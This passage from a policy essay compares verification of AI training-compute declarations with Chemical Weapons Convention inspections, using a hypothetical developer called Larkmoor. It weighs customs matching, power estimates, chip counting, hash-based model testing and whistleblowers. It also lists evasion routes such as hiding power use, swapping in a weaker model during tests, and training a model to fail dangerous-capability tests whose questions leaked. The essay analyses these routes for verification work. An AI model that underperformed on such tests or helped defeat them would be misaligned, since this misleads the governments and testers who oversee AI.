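Inspection is much easier when there are few sites. American officials expected their abandoned reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. If each had four large data centres, inspectors could visit all 60 sites three times a year with 180 inspections. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, but an average OCPF could still expect to wait 32 years for a visit. An extra OPCW inspection costs roughly €31,000, so 180 visits at that rate would cost about €5.6 million a year, though AI hardware specialists might cost more than chemists.

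If each visit had a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, three visits would together have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.5^3), compared with about 14 per cent over ten years for an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). This assumes the visits are independent, but a trick that fools the first team may well fool the next two.

Visits also have to come at the right time. If inspectors chose three days of the year at random, the chance that at least one fell during Larkmoor's 90-day run would be only about 57 per cent. Permanent teams like those under the first START treaty would avoid this problem. Keeping teams at 60 sites is at least conceivable, although keeping them at more than 4,000 chemical plants is not. A team at the gate could count racks of chips going in and out, but it could not stop someone from leaving with the model's weights on a portable drive. The number of sites would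 grow if governments lowered their thresholds to keep up with better training methods.

### How anyone could check Larkmoor's figure

Ways to check an AI declaration range from ordinary customs work to devices that nobody has built, and most have a counterpart in the CWC.

#### Matching chip exports with imports

An AI agreement could copy the OPCW's comparison of exports and imports. Wasil and colleagues, in their study of verification methods, suggest using customs records to look for imports of advanced chips that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need. Chips should be easier to match than chemicals, because officials can count them and do not have to calculate how much pure chemical a 65 per cent solution contains.

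If exporters record shipping 150,000 accelerators to a country that declares data centres holding 100,000, the other 50,000 may be in warehouses, in small firms, on their way to a third country or in a hidden cluster. A hidden cluster of that size could repeat Larkmoor's run in 180 days if its chips matched Larkmoor's and averaged the same 35 per cent of top speed. Officials could not tell from customs figures which explanation is right, but they would have a reason to ask. The United States already checks on some exported military goods before and after shipment through the State Department's Blue Lantern programme.

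A country that makes its own chips or relies on older ones can avoid this check. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, as it tried to build its own. If it succeeds, foreign customs records will show less of its computing over time. Wasil and colleagues therefore also propose inspecting chip factories to count their output. The inspections would resemble the OPCW's checks on production at a Schedule 2 plant, but no country admits foreign inspectors to its chip factories for this purpose.

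#### Comparing capacity with declared runs

At 35 per cent of its top speed, Larkmoor's cluster could perform 1.1 × 10^27 operations in a year. The declared run accounts for a quarter of that, and the remaining 8.3 × 10^26 would be enough for three more runs of the same size. A rival government that received only the cluster's capacity and the size of the run would not know how the rest was used. Larkmoor's declaration attributes it to experiments, customers and its own AI researchers, but the only evidence for these entries is the company's own statement.

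A chemical inspector would check the invoices, and an AI inspector could similarly compare customers' bills with the computing that Larkmoor claims to have spent on serving them. Experiments and internal research have no customers, so they could not be checked this way. Those two entries add up to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the declared run.

The total is uncertain too. If the chips actually averaged 40 per cent of their top speed, the cluster would have performed another 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for an undeclared run above a 10^26 threshold. Electricity use offers an outside check. Wasil and colleagues argue that someone with accurate measurements of a data centre's power supply could estimate how much computing it had done, but they expect such estimates to reveal only large violations. Economists have similarly used electricity figures to question China's reported growth. An owner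 could hide the power use by building next to a power station, conceal the heat by pumping it into a large body of water, or spread the work over several smaller sites. Meter readings also cannot distinguish electricity used for training from electricity used to answer customers.

#### Managed access to a data centre

Inspectors could check the hardware without touching the software. Suppose Larkmoor's 100,000 accelerators sit in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Managers could log off the screens and cover the network diagrams, and the inspectors would then pick servers at random to open, much as the CWC uses random selection for buildings. If one server in 20 held something other than the declared chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such server (1 − 0.95^60).

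Counting chips confirms capacity but doesn't show what the chips computed. Wasil and colleagues think that detecting an undeclared training run would probably require chips that log their activity. Chips could also report their location or send an alert when used for a forbidden purpose. These ideas still need development, and nobody knows how well they would withstand an owner trying to defeat them. Until they are ready, inspectors would depend on the developer's own records, which they could compare with staff interviews and perhaps with parts of the code.

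#### Testing a model without taking it away

The closest match to blinded chemical analysis is a test in which the model stays on Larkmoor's computers. The testers send it questions, read the answers and report only whether it passed an agreed level. National institutes already test models without having the weights, but the companies they work with want to cooperate.

A rival would need to know that it was testing the right model. Larkmoor could run the model's weights file through a standard calculation that produces a short string of characters called a hash. Any change to the file would produce a different hash, and nobody could reconstruct the weights from it. Larkmoor could declare the hash when training ended, and testers could ask for it again before they began. But because Larkmoor's own computer would do the calculation, Larkmoor could report the declared model's hash while a weaker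 model answered the questions. Preventing this would require hardware that both governments trusted.

Testers of AI models also have secrets to protect, whereas in chemical sampling only the host does. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons has to include dangerous questions, and a developer who saw them in advance could train the model to fail them.

#### People who know

The IAEA learned about Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 after an exiled opposition group exposed it. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological programme, and Syrian experts led the OPCW to the cylinders near Aleppo. A hidden AI training run would need many people, and some might talk if it were safe and worthwhile. Wasil and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting channels, legal protection and rewards, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and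 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement.

An authoritarian government can silence employees by threatening their families, and any government can keep a secret project small. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person. OPCW inspectors can also question a plant's staff in person, but officials from the host government are usually nearby, which would discourage most people from confessing anything.

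| Check | CWC counterpart | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching chip exports and imports | Comparing trade declarations | Partly. Customs records exist, but no treaty requires governments to match them |
| Comparing capacity with declared runs | Mass balance | Only as a rough estimate |
| Counting chips on site | Inspection of a plant | Technically yes, but rivals have not agreed to admit each other |
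| Reading activity logs on chips | Production records | No, not in a form that a rival could trust |
| Testing a model on the developer's computers | Blinded analysis | Yes with a cooperative company, no with a suspected cheat |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Questioning plant staff | Yes, but the protection of witnesses varies by country |

Used together, today's working checks could expose an undeclared cluster of Larkmoor's size more easily than an undeclared run inside a declared cluster. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will each catch what the others miss. That works best when the methods fail for different reasons, as customs checks and factory inspections do. Power estimates, bills and logs could all fail together if one company controlled the records.

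### Can a government report honestly on its own AI companies?

Some objections would remain even if every technical check worked. They concern the governments through which the data would pass.

#### Customers and competitors

A government that buys Larkmoor's models for its armed forces has a reason to understate what the models can do. It also competes with the states that send it their declarations. In November, Bessent said American AI companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably expect Washington to use a Chinese declaration to protect that lead.

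Chips make the conflict worse. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres overseas. A Chinese developer that declared such a cluster would have shown American officials a gap in the controls to close. A CWC member has less to fear, because declaring lawful thiodiglycol doesn't usually lead a foreign government to cut off the supply.

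The chemical treaty also passes data through governments with a stake in it, which is the usual reply to this concern. An AI agreement could forbid officials to use declarations for export controls, but they cannot forget what they have read, and the declaring state would struggle to prove misuse. Rivals would have less to exploit if a secretariat kept the exact figures confidential and reported only whether they were within agreed limits. Inspectors would still have to check the figures on site, because Larkmoor's government could help its favourite supplier to misreport them.

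#### Withholding for national security

Governments will want to leave out military systems, as the European AI Act already does, although those systems worry rivals most. The CWC faced the same problem with protective research, and it lets states do a little sensitive work if they declare where it happens. An AI agreement could similarly require a government to declare the size and date of a military training run but not its purpose. This would help somewhat, since a rival could at least compare the total computing with the country's known chips. But a government that considered even the size sensitive would refuse, and Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI requires neither of them to disclose anything.

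#### Lying

Syria misled the OPCW for more than a decade, and a false AI declaration could mislead other states for as long. Late discovery would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. If governments declared the previous year's activity by 31 March, as they do under the CWC, a rival would learn of Larkmoor's run ten months after it ended, when a better model might already have replaced it. Advance notice, which the CWC requires for planned Schedule 2 production, would help because a rival could watch the data centre during the run, but a government planning to lie would not give it.

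Defenders of declarations reply that a false one is still harder to sustain than silence. A government hiding 50,000 accelerators would have to explain the import records, the power supply and the absence of the engineers who run them, and other states could question each explanation. They might not get honest answers, but Syria's 20 amendments show that specific questions about a written declaration can force admissions that general suspicion does not.

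#### Inspectors as spies

An inspector from a rival state might be an intelligence officer. A visit to Larkmoor's data centre could reveal its network layout and its guards' routines, and a device left behind a rack might send data out for months. The worst loss from a chemical inspection is usually the secret of one process, but an AI inspection could lead to the theft of the whole model.

Most of the protection for private data would come from keeping inspectors away from it. Inspectors can count chips without logging in to any computer, and guards can search them as they enter and leave. The host could refuse particular inspectors, as under the CWC, or both sides could accept only inspectors from third countries. Measuring equipment is harder to agree on, because neither side will trust the other's instruments. The inspectors could bring several identical instruments and let the host choose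 one at random to take apart. A careful company would probably accept a count of its hardware more readily than a review of its code.

#### A cluster in another country

Under the CWC, the country where a plant stands declares it. Suppose Larkmoor rents 50,000 accelerators in another country from a cloud company and uses them remotely to train a model. The host government can see the building and its electricity bill but may not know what the tenant is training. Larkmoor's home government can question the engineers but has no right to enter the building. If the cloud company is based in a third country, that government may also have a claim to the figures.

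Under one workable rule, the host state would declare the cluster and the developer's home state would declare the run. An international body could then compare the two declarations, as the OPCW does with exports and imports, and count the computing only once. The scheme would fail if either country stayed outside the agreement. It would also need a rule for developers that set up a subsidiary wherever reporting requirements were lightest.

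Governments are already moving to control foreign clusters, though not in order to declare them. The November chip rule restricts who may rent them, and Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carries that out, more American runs will take place on American soil, where one government could declare both the cluster and the run. Other states would have no declaration from a separate host country to compare with Washington's, and would have to rely on inspectors or trust Washington.
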